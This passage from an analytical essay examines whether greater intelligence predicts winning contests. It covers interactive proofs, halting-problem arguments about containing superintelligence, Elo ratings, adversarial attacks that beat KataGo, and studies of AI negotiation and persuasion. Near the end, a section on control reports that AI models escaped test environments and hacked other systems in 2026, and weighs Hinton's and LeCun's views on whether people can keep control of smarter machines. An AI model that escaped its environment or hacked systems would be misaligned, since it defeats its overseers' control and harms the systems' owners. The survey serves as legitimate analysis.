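The theorem also limits what a prover can prove to this verifier. A computer with polynomial memory can work out the best answers any prover could give, so a prover with more power than that can't prove anything more.

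*The sum-check protocol* describes the main building block of Shamir's proof, a way to check an enormous sum. Logical questions become arithmetic if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "And" becomes multiplication, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and the number of ways to make a formula true becomes the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms.

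A sum with two variables shows how the check works. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* + *y* + 2*xy*, with all arithmetic done using remainders after division by 101. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the four values of *f* are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct total is 10. Suppose the prover claims 12.

1. The verifier asks for *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 8*x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends a false formula, such as 8*x* + 2, whose values add up to 12.
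2. The verifier picks a random *x* from 0 to 100, say 5. The false formula gives 42 and the true one gives 41, so the prover now has to defend a false total for *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1).
3. The verifier asks for *f*(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true formula is 11*y* + 15. The prover needs values that add up to 42, so it sends, for example, 12*y* + 15.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7, and calculates *f*(5, 7) itself. The result is 92, but the prover's formula gives 99, so the verifier rejects the claim.

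The prover's false claim goes undetected only if a random choice hits a point where its false formula agrees with the true one. Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* starts from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, so two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. The formulas here are straight lines, which agree at one point at most, so a false claim passes both rounds with probability at most 2 in 101. With 100 variables, straight-line formulas and a prime number near a trillion in place of 101, that bound is about 1 in 10 billion, and the verifier calculates *f* once instead of 10³⁰ times.

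Questions about games alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply". Shamir handled them by using products as well as sums, and added steps to keep the degrees of the polynomials from growing too large.

### Two provers who cannot communicate

A verifier can check even more if it questions two provers separately, as a detective does with two suspects. Suppose they claim that three colours are enough to colour a certain map so that no neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a border at random, asks the first prover for the colours of the countries on both sides, and asks the second for the colour of one of them, also chosen at random. It rejects the claim if the first prover gives both countries the same colour or the provers disagree.

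If no such colouring exists, the second prover's answers must give the same colour to both countries on at least one border. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, so it contradicts the second prover about at least one of the countries. The verifier asks the second prover about that country at least half the time. On a map with 1,000 borders, each round therefore catches the provers with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000, and their chance of surviving 20,000 rounds is less than 1 in 20,000. If the provers could talk during a round, the second could avoid being caught by repeating the first one's answer.

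Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle by questioning several provers, and two are enough. NEXP contains every question for which "yes" has a written proof of at most exponential length. A 100-symbol question could have a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, which the verifier could never read. Checking random spots would almost always miss a single error, so the protocol has the provers encode the proof as a polynomial, which spreads any error over most of the places the verifier might check. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and is probably much larger, though nobody has proved this.

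### What the guarantees assume

The verifier's coin tosses have to be unpredictable. Otherwise the prover could work out every question in advance, and the conversation would establish no more than a written proof. In the graph protocol the tosses also have to stay private, because a prover who saw them would always name the right graph. The sum-check method works with visible coins as long as the verifier tosses them after the prover has sent its formula. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that every statement with an interactive proof has one with visible coins.

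The verifier also has to run exactly as specified. The one-in-a-million figure for 20 rounds covers only lucky guesses by the prover. If there is a 1% chance that the verifier's program contains a flaw the prover can exploit, running more rounds won't reduce that chance. A prover who can rewrite or bribe the verifier doesn't need to guess. The guarantee protects the verifier from being fooled, but the verifier may never learn the answer because it can't force the prover to take part.

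A more basic condition for proof is a precisely stated question, and most questions between real parties fail it. A weak chess player could in principle verify that a move wins by force because the rules define winning, but no comparable definition settles whether a treaty is "good for us". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes Bertrand Russell's warning that anything precise is remote from what we normally think. We could ask about tariff revenue instead, but a proof about tariff revenue might not tell us whether the treaty is good for us.

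The answers to some precise questions can't be verified either, because the verifier lacks the facts that settle them. The verifier in the graph problem has complete copies of both graphs, but a house buyer doesn't have a complete description of the ground under the house. A surveyor with unlimited computing power could prove what follows from a set of measurements, but not that the measurements are correct.

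### Arguments from the halting problem

Several papers use computability theory to argue that nobody can determine in advance what a superintelligent program will do. They rely on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write another that applies it to its own code, then stops if the answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops".

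*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends this to harm. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops. A checker that could always determine whether a program will cause harm could therefore determine whether any given T stops, which is impossible. The paper then assumes that a superintelligent machine can run every possible program, and concludes that no algorithm can contain it in all cases. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* presented this to the public as a result about control.

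They also cite Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, such as "never outputs 7". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

These proofs do not measure intelligence. A program only has to be able to simulate a universal machine to count as superintelligent in the formal argument. A short interpreter for BF, the eight-command language that Legg and Veness used, can do that if it has enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

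The limit also applies to every checker, however powerful. A superintelligent program can't decide in general whether programs written by children will stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) points out that even an imaginary machine that could solve the ordinary halting problem couldn't solve it for machines like itself. Even if A is more intelligent than B, neither can decide everything about all the programs the other might write, so the theorem gives neither an advantage.

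### What remains provable

Many individual programs are easy to predict despite the halting problem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), an early version of the argument, acknowledges that an algorithm may solve the problem for some inputs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. It also notes that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

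Even some hard cases have turned out to be provable. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 machines with only five internal states that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. By 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge had proved whether each five-state machine halts when started on a blank tape, using general methods for most machines and separate proofs for the hardest.

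Programmers can also choose programs that are easier to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the argument about arbitrary programs. But they show how to build infinitely many programs that provably have a desired property, by combining proven parts in ways that preserve it. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) compares this kind of restriction to type systems in programming languages. If a compiler rejects every program that might add a number to a name, it will reject some harmless ones, but the programs it accepts will never make that mistake.

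Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties that depend on how a program works. For example, we can easily decide whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Fox uses this distinction to dispute Alfonseca and colleagues' further claim that nobody can decide whether a machine is intelligent. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers at once, so intelligence probably depends partly on speed. If so, Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that intelligence is undecidable, although it may be undecidable for another reason.

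A defender can reply that a superintelligent program would be too general for these restrictions. CSER answers that its designers could prevent it from running arbitrary programs. That is possible in principle, but Franco and Gershenson (2026) observe in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that present AI agents write and run code. They prove that no algorithm can predict for every such agent whether it will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. However, they attribute the impossibility to the programs, and their proof uses an agent that only runs one program and then another.

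In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a particular fixed system may be verifiable, but proves that no general algorithm can tell whether a system that modifies itself will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting safety certificates. This seems too strong. A program that rewrites only its own greeting behaves differently after every change, yet we can prove that no version of it will delete a file.

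### Programs with finite limits

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a larger computer can settle whether a program on a smaller one will stop, though Melo and colleagues warn that the larger one may have to be enormous. Franco and Gershenson find that their own question becomes decidable once the agent's context, values and running time are bounded. But it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast way to solve PSPACE-complete questions.

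Shamir's theorem covers exactly this class, so a verifier with little computing power could check the answer to Franco and Gershenson's bounded question with the help of an untrusted prover, whether the answer is yes or no. The prover might need an astronomical amount of time, so the theorem doesn't show that any real party could be that prover. Someone would also have to specify which programs are dangerous. Franco and Gershenson assume this has been done, and note that Alice may regard a program as safe if it harms only Bob.

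## Testing the predictions on real contests

A proof can settle a precisely stated question, but most contests are games, bargains or arguments. A measure of ability might reliably predict their results without a theorem, just as people could rely on heat flowing from hot to cold before they could explain it. This is easiest to check in competitive games, because players have long records against many opponents and each new game is another test of the forecast.

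### What an Elo rating assumes

An Elo rating is a number fitted to a player's past results so that the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A's rating is *d* points higher than B's, A's expected score is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 0.91. These scores correspond to odds of about 3.16 to 1 and 10 to 1, so each additional 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.16. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A is 400 above C, and the formula predicts that A will score 0.91 on average against C, even if they have never met.

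This forecast relies on transitivity and additivity. A game is transitive if A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. It is additive if A's odds against C also equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. A game can be transitive without being additive. For example, if A scores 0.76 against B, B scores 0.76 against C, and A scores only 0.80 against C, Elo ranks the three players correctly but overestimates A's chances against C.

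Within one game, Elo ratings come close to meeting the four requirements. They rank every rated player, they depend on games played before the contest, and the Elo formula turns a difference in ratings into a definite *p*. They are robust if a different set of opponents would have produced the same order. An Elo rating measures skill at one game rather than intelligence, but if a single number can't predict results within one game, it is unlikely to do better across every kind of contest.

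### Cycles among middling players

Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, another always paper and the third always scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts an even match between any two of them, although every result is certain.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that in games people enjoy, cycles like this are common among middling strategies and rarer among the strongest. They also expect few cycles among the very weakest, because it takes some skill to lose to everybody. This gives the spinning top shape in the title, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

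Go provably allows long cycles of programs, in which each program beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Two programs can use their opening moves to exchange identifiers. Each places stones only in its own half of the board, and the order in which it fills the 180 points there can encode about 1,000 bits. Both programs then look up the pair in a shared list, and the one listed as the loser resigns. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern among 47 strategies.

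Nobody plays Go like that, so the proof doesn't show how common cycles are in practice. To measure this, Czarnecki and colleagues took several games and, for each one, had roughly a thousand computer players of varying strength play each other, including some that were trying to lose. They worked out the best mixed strategy over all the players, put every player it uses into a top group, removed that group and repeated the process with the rest. If a group has only one member, that player is the best of those left, while a large group contains many players who counter one another. The groups were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends, as the hypothesis predicts. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of Chinese chess, with the most cycles at middle ratings.

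Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, doesn't fit the pattern. The groups kept growing as the players got stronger, because a strong player has to mix more and more allocations to stay unpredictable. Czarnecki and colleagues explain the difference by noting that theorists invented Blotto to study strategy, whereas people keep playing chess and Go partly because practice is rewarded. This is a reason for caution about general principles, since wars, elections and lawsuits didn't become common by rewarding skill fairly, and dividing limited forces among several fronts is closer to Blotto than to chess.

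### Games that are transitive but not additive

Elo can rank players wrongly even without cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player examples. In one of them, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time, so the correct order is A, B, C. But if every pair plays equally often, A averages 1.10 points from one game against each opponent and B averages 1.40, because B beats C much more often than A does. The fitted ratings put B about 77 points above A and predict that A will win 39% of games against B, when the true figure is 55%.

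They fix this by giving each player a second number, for consistency, and multiplying the rating gap by the consistency of both players. If the gap is 200 points and both have a consistency of 1, the stronger player's expected score is the usual 0.76. If one of them has a consistency of 0.5, the gap counts as only 100 points and the expected score falls to 0.64. An inconsistent player therefore loses to weaker opponents and beats stronger ones more often than a consistent player with the same rating.

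How much this matters depends on the game. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, Elo's forecasts were typically wrong by about 28 percentage points, while the two-number system was almost exact. Bertrand and colleagues also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a computer war game. Among chess players who had met often enough for reliable estimates, they found no sign of a dominant cycle. StarCraft also looked transitive overall, but less so than chess. The chess data cover only strong players, for whom the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles anyway.

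These results support the limited principle that, in an established game among players who regularly face each other, the higher-rated player will usually win, and the size of the rating gap predicts fairly well how often.

### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Go provides an exception. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These programs could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But during training they played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how its neural network would respond to any position.

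*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's page of sample games, reports that the best attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

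The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and an amateur beats the attacker, forming a cycle among players of enormously different strength. If the attacker's results against ordinary players put it 2,000 points below KataGo, the Elo formula would predict that it beats KataGo about once in 100,000 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. The table gives some of the results, including one from their summary, *Beyond the Board*. A search step is roughly one position the program examines before it moves, and KataGo needs fewer than a few thousand steps to outplay any human.

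| Defending program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more such practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

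The defences worked well against attacks the defender had already faced. A KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94% of games without search, and later versions stopped losing to it. But further training raised that attacker's win rate from zero to as high as 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. The version hardened by nine rounds of attack and defence lost 81% of its games to a new attacker when it used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. This version was harder to beat, but Tseng and colleagues found no defence that withstood every new attacker.

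The researchers built the program in the last row to test whether the type of neural network caused the vulnerability. It used a transformer, the design behind large language models, and was still vulnerable. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself and so rarely meets positions that neither copy would aim for.

In August 2026 KataGo switched its own training to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. The 2024 tests didn't include these networks, so they don't show whether a newly trained attacker would still succeed. Higher ratings don't show this either, because the project calculates them from games between KataGo networks. It varies the opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these games wouldn't expose a weakness that all the networks share.

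The attacks seem to conflict with the spinning-top hypothesis, since KataGo should be near the top, where cycles are rare. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that KataGo was further from the top than its rating suggested, because a player near the top would have no such weakness. This reply is consistent, but it means that a player's rating alone isn't enough to tell whether the player is in the region where cycles are rare.

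The attackers play badly, but the people and computers that produced them carried out a long, well-designed search for a weakness. If we count them as part of the attacking side, the gap in intelligence is much less clear, so it would be misleading to call this simply stupidity defeating intelligence. The experiment also gave the attackers something close to a copy of the opponent's program, and the theorems about prediction games show that such a copy can make up for having much less computing power. A general principle would at least have to specify whether the weaker side can study the stronger one in advance, and whether the stronger one can learn from its defeats.

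### People of unequal ability

Go is a zero-sum game with fixed rules, and if both players play perfectly, the best move in a position doesn't depend on who the opponent is. Guessing games differ because a player has to predict what the others will choose. In one common version, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and names 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason this way names 22, and repeating the argument leads towards 0, which is the equilibrium.

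A player who works all this out and names 0 may still do badly. If a large group averages 50, the target is about 33, so 22 is a better guess than 0. Gill and Prowse (2016) found that more able players adjust to their opponents in such games. Their advantage therefore comes partly from judging how far their opponents will reason, and it would shrink if they knew nothing about them. Someone who predicts results from a gap in ability also needs to know what each side knows about the other.

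Ability can also change how much there is to win. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose they each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by refusing to cooperate. But suppose that after every round there is a 75% chance of another, so that the game lasts four rounds on average, and that a betrayed partner never cooperates again. Steady cooperation then scores 12 points on average, while betraying the partner in the first round scores 8, with 5 from that round and an average total of 3 from the later ones.

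To see the benefit of cooperating in a repeated game, a player must weigh an immediate gain against later losses. The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos found that greater cognitive ability raises cooperation in such games. More intelligence therefore need not mean more conflict, and where both players gain from cooperating, two clever players may each do better than two less clever ones would.

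This depends on the incentives as much as on ability. If the chance of another round is only 25%, steady cooperation earns 4 points on average and betrayal earns about 5.3, so a player who calculates correctly will betray a partner of this kind. The finding is also about how much able people cooperate, not how an able player and a less able one would divide the gains. The differences between participants in such experiments are small compared with the gaps that the boldest principles are about.

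### Negotiation between AI models

Negotiation combines both kinds of problem, because the parties can create value together and then have to divide it. AI models are convenient subjects, since an experimenter can give a strong and a weak model the same instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) did this with language models bargaining over supply contracts with some relevant information kept private. Its fixed prompts and balanced design make it possible to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the instructions and the bargaining position.

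The benchmark is a pair of ideal negotiators who draw correct conclusions from the offers made.

| | Language models | Ideal negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share left after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. The evidence that capability had an effect was much weaker once losses from delay were included. Delay caused the largest loss, using up almost a third of the value the models had found. These figures measure the two sides' combined gains. They don't show that the more capable side wins, because a model can increase the total without getting a larger share of it.

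Knowing what the other side wanted didn't reliably improve models' results in negotiations over several issues at once. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some models their opponent's preferences. For example, a buyer who learns that the seller cares far more about the delivery date than about the price should give way on the date in exchange for a discount. The models understood the preferences accurately and early, and often responded to them, but they didn't consistently ask for anything valuable in return. The opening offers influenced the final deal more than how much each side valued the different issues.

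Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. This is a practical example of the earlier objection to prediction games that Alice could foresee what Bob would do and still choose badly.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the strength of each side's position instead. Some sellers had a good alternative buyer and plenty of time, while others had neither. The models mostly did not adjust to this difference. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. One small model got the highest possible seller's price, $235,000, in four of the six scenarios, so its results depended little on which side had the advantage. The models included GPT-4.1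 nano and other small systems well behind the best of 2026, and newer ones may use a strong position better.

These experiments support the claim that more capable models make better deals. They offer little support for the stronger claim that a more capable negotiator takes advantage of a less capable one. They also show that a negotiator can model its opponent well without getting more out of the deal.

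### Persuasion

The clearest results for AI systems come from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI models and people change others' minds in written conversation. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group had a neutral conversation instead. The table shows, in points on that scale, how much more each kind of human persuader moved opinions than the neutral conversation did, and how much more AI moved them than each kind of human did.

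| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. The last row comes from a separate experiment comparing AI and debaters, so its two figures add up to a slightly different total from those in the other rows.

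The persuaders had the same task and issues but wrote at different speeds. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

They attribute most of the advantage to the amount of information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits, and the average number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. Whether this counts as superior intelligence depends on the definition. AI would get some credit for speed under the anytime test, but it might only match the coached debaters under a definition based on the quality of each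 reply.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, though in this experiment they were working by text.

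Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. AI's advantage would therefore matter much more in a contest decided the next day than in one decided the next year, unless AI could keep talking to people in the meantime.

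The experiments compare persuaders with each other, so they don't test whether a more intelligent party can talk a less intelligent one into anything. The participants had agreed to take part and had little reason to resist. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the target's knowledge affects how much a persuader's advantage matters.

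### What a given advantage is worth

How much a difference in ability affects the outcome depends on how much chance is involved. A player 200 Elo points ahead wins 76% of single games if we ignore draws, but 94% of best-of-seven matches, because luck tends to even out over several games. If a coin toss decides half of all games, the stronger player wins only 63% of them, as if the gap were about 92 points. A principle that holds over a long series of contests may therefore be nearly useless for predicting a single one.

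Starting resources can outweigh ability. Suppose A wins 55% of rounds against B, each round moves one chip from the loser to the winner, and they play until one has all 20 chips.

| A's chips at the start | B's chips at the start | Chance that A wins everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 88% |
| 3 | 17 | 46% |
| 1 | 19 | 19% |

A is the better player in every row, but with only three chips, a short run of bad luck can eliminate A. If A could keep borrowing chips, its greater skill would eventually put it ahead. A principle that the more intelligent party wins in the end therefore has to assume that this party survives its early losses.

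In Go, head starts and thinking time can make up for skill. The Korean champion Shin Jin-seo reportedly won two of three games against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone head start. KataGo's developers estimate that doubling a computer's speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 0.70 to 0.81 against the same program at the original speed. At that rate, a program 600 points stronger than its opponent would lose roughly its whole advantage if it had an eighth of the opponent's thinking time.

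But extra resources help more against some opponents than others. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 steps to 10 million takes about eleven doublings, which would add more than 1,600 points if the estimate held that far. Against the attacker trained by Wang and colleagues, the increase cut KataGo's losses from 97% to 72%, a gain of only about 460 points. Most of the extra search went into positions that KataGo still misjudged.

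The rules matter too, as the persuasion experiment showed with its limit on message length. One easily overlooked rule is who prepares last. In the nine rounds of attack and defence run by Tseng and colleagues, each new defender learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time at a moderate search setting. The next attacker, though not a good Go player, then trained against that defender and usually won, at least when the defender searched very little.

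## Judging the best-known claims about unequal intelligence

Ratings predict results fairly well within an established game, but the best-known claims about unequal intelligence are much broader. They concern who controls whom, why people dominate other apes, what happens when machines design machines, and whether we can predict that an agent will succeed when we can't predict its moves.

### Control by a less intelligent party

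Hinton bases his claim on a search for counterexamples. *FLASHPOINTS #12* (Leslie, 2023) quotes him as knowing no cases of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". In an interview published a month earlier, in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he did allow one, a mother controlled by her baby, but he didn't take much comfort from it. He said that the mother is wired so that she can't stand the crying, that she cares about the baby's welfare, and that the gap between them is smaller than the one he expects between people and machines. He didn't count Covid, although it disrupts our lives, because the virus makes no decisions and is "not in charge".

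By August 2025 Hinton had made the exception his plan. Futurism quotes him as saying of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." A machine able to rewrite its own code could delete a maternal instinct. Hinton answered this worry in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. He wants designers to give machines the same attitude to their instincts.

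With these qualifications, the principle is roughly that if A is much more intelligent than B, wants something different and isn't built to care about B, then B won't keep control of A for long. This is better than the slogan because it doesn't conflict with the case of the mother, and it covers only large gaps, where different measures are most likely to agree on the ranking.

Cuckoos are a harder case for the principle than babies. A cuckoo chick hatches in a reed warbler's nest, pushes out the warbler's eggs and begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood. The adult warblers keep feeding it after it has outgrown them. The chick is hardly more intelligent than the warblers, and they gain nothing from feeding it. A defender can fairly reply that the principle doesn't apply to warblers because they are built to care for whatever begs in their nest. But that reply shows a weakness in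 Hinton's plan, since an instinct to care can end up serving someone it wasn't meant for.

Whether parasites are a counterexample to the principle depends on what "control" means. Some fungi make an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws to it, a good position for spreading the fungus's spores. If controlling something means deciding what it should do, the fungus doesn't control the ant any more than Covid controls the people it infects. This meaning keeps the principle true by excluding everything that has no mind. If control means reliably making something act to one's own advantage, the fungus does control the ant, and the principle is false unless we add the condition that B can't tamper with A's nervous system. This condition matters for AI because the people who build a system can alter its machinery.

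The AI researcher Yann LeCun prefers political rule as a counterexample. Futurism quotes him as saying that political, business and military leaders have advisers who are often smarter than they are. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects scientists to direct AI systems much as professors direct doctoral students, and to stay in charge even of systems that are better at research.

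These cases refute the principle for small gaps in intelligence, but they don't test it for large ones. They are also less clear-cut than they look. A minister obeys a dull president partly because courts, police and other ministers would enforce his orders, so he isn't controlling her with his mind alone. Such control also doesn't always last. In 751 Pepin the Short, the Frankish king's chief official, deposed the king and took the throne.

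LeCun's confidence also depends on the assumption that engineers will give AI assistants a hardwired drive to submit. Hinton thinks machines will be too intelligent to stay submissive, and hopes instead that they will care for people as a mother cares for her child. Both therefore expect the outcome to depend on the machine's motives as well as its intelligence, but they disagree about which motives designers can build in and make last.

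The evidence for a link between intelligence and control is weaker than the lack of exceptions suggests. Hinton's supporting examples include chickens and tiger cubs, and in such cases the more intelligent party is always human, so they are closer to one observation than to many. Even twenty independent pairs would not be enough, because if the less intelligent party controlled the more intelligent one in a tenth of all pairs, a sample of twenty would still contain no example 12% of the time. Control of any kind is also uncommon between wild species. Crows and gulls, for example, don't control each other. We would therefore find few cases of control by the less intelligent even if intelligence had no effect on control.

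Recent incidents only partly support the principle. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports Hinton's view that people won't keep control by "just outthinking them", and his observation that a cyberattacker has to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance, at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds 63% of the time. But this advantage comes from the number of attempts, so a less intelligent attacker could have it too. Repeated chances can also work against the machine. If a system has to stay hidden and has an independent 1% chance of discovery each day, people will find it within a hundred days 63% of the time. The escapes show that a system can get out of a particular enclosure, but they don't show that it has to be more intelligent than its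 builders to do so.

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, complains to Leslie that Hinton hasn't defined his terms. He compares calling a machine smarter than us to calling a car a faster runner, when a few stairs would stop a Formula One car. This is a good objection to the slogan, which covers every setting. It is weaker against a version that specifies the setting, because nobody doubts that the car would win on a racetrack.

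### Humans and other apes

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem, because the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans, their more intelligent relatives, decide.

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the difference between humans and chimpanzees with Nobel Prizes in Chemistry. Over thirty years humans won 77 and chimpanzees won none. Another page, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, adds that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can descend for miles, but people in metal vehicles have flown faster and dived deeper. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute these feats to versatile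 minds rather than special instincts, because our ancestors never had to fly or live in the deep sea.

But people 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and they didn't build submarines. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our species succeeded because its members learn from each other and accumulate what they learn. He gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people living in the same area knew how to prepare the local plants safely. Nothing suggests that the explorers were less intelligent, but they lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to build up.

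Henrich also gives a numerical example with two imaginary groups. Each member of the first group has one friend to learn from and a 1 in 10 chance of working out a certain invention in a lifetime. Each member of the second has ten friends but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working it out. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend.

Let *s* be the share of a group that ends up with the invention. A loner misses out only if he neither invents it nor learns it, so *s* = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *s*/2), which gives 18%. For the sociable group, *s* = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − *s*/2)¹⁰, which gives 99.9%. The invention is more than five times as common in the sociable group, even though the loners are a hundred times as inventive. An observer who tested members one at a time would wrongly expect the loners to have the better tools.

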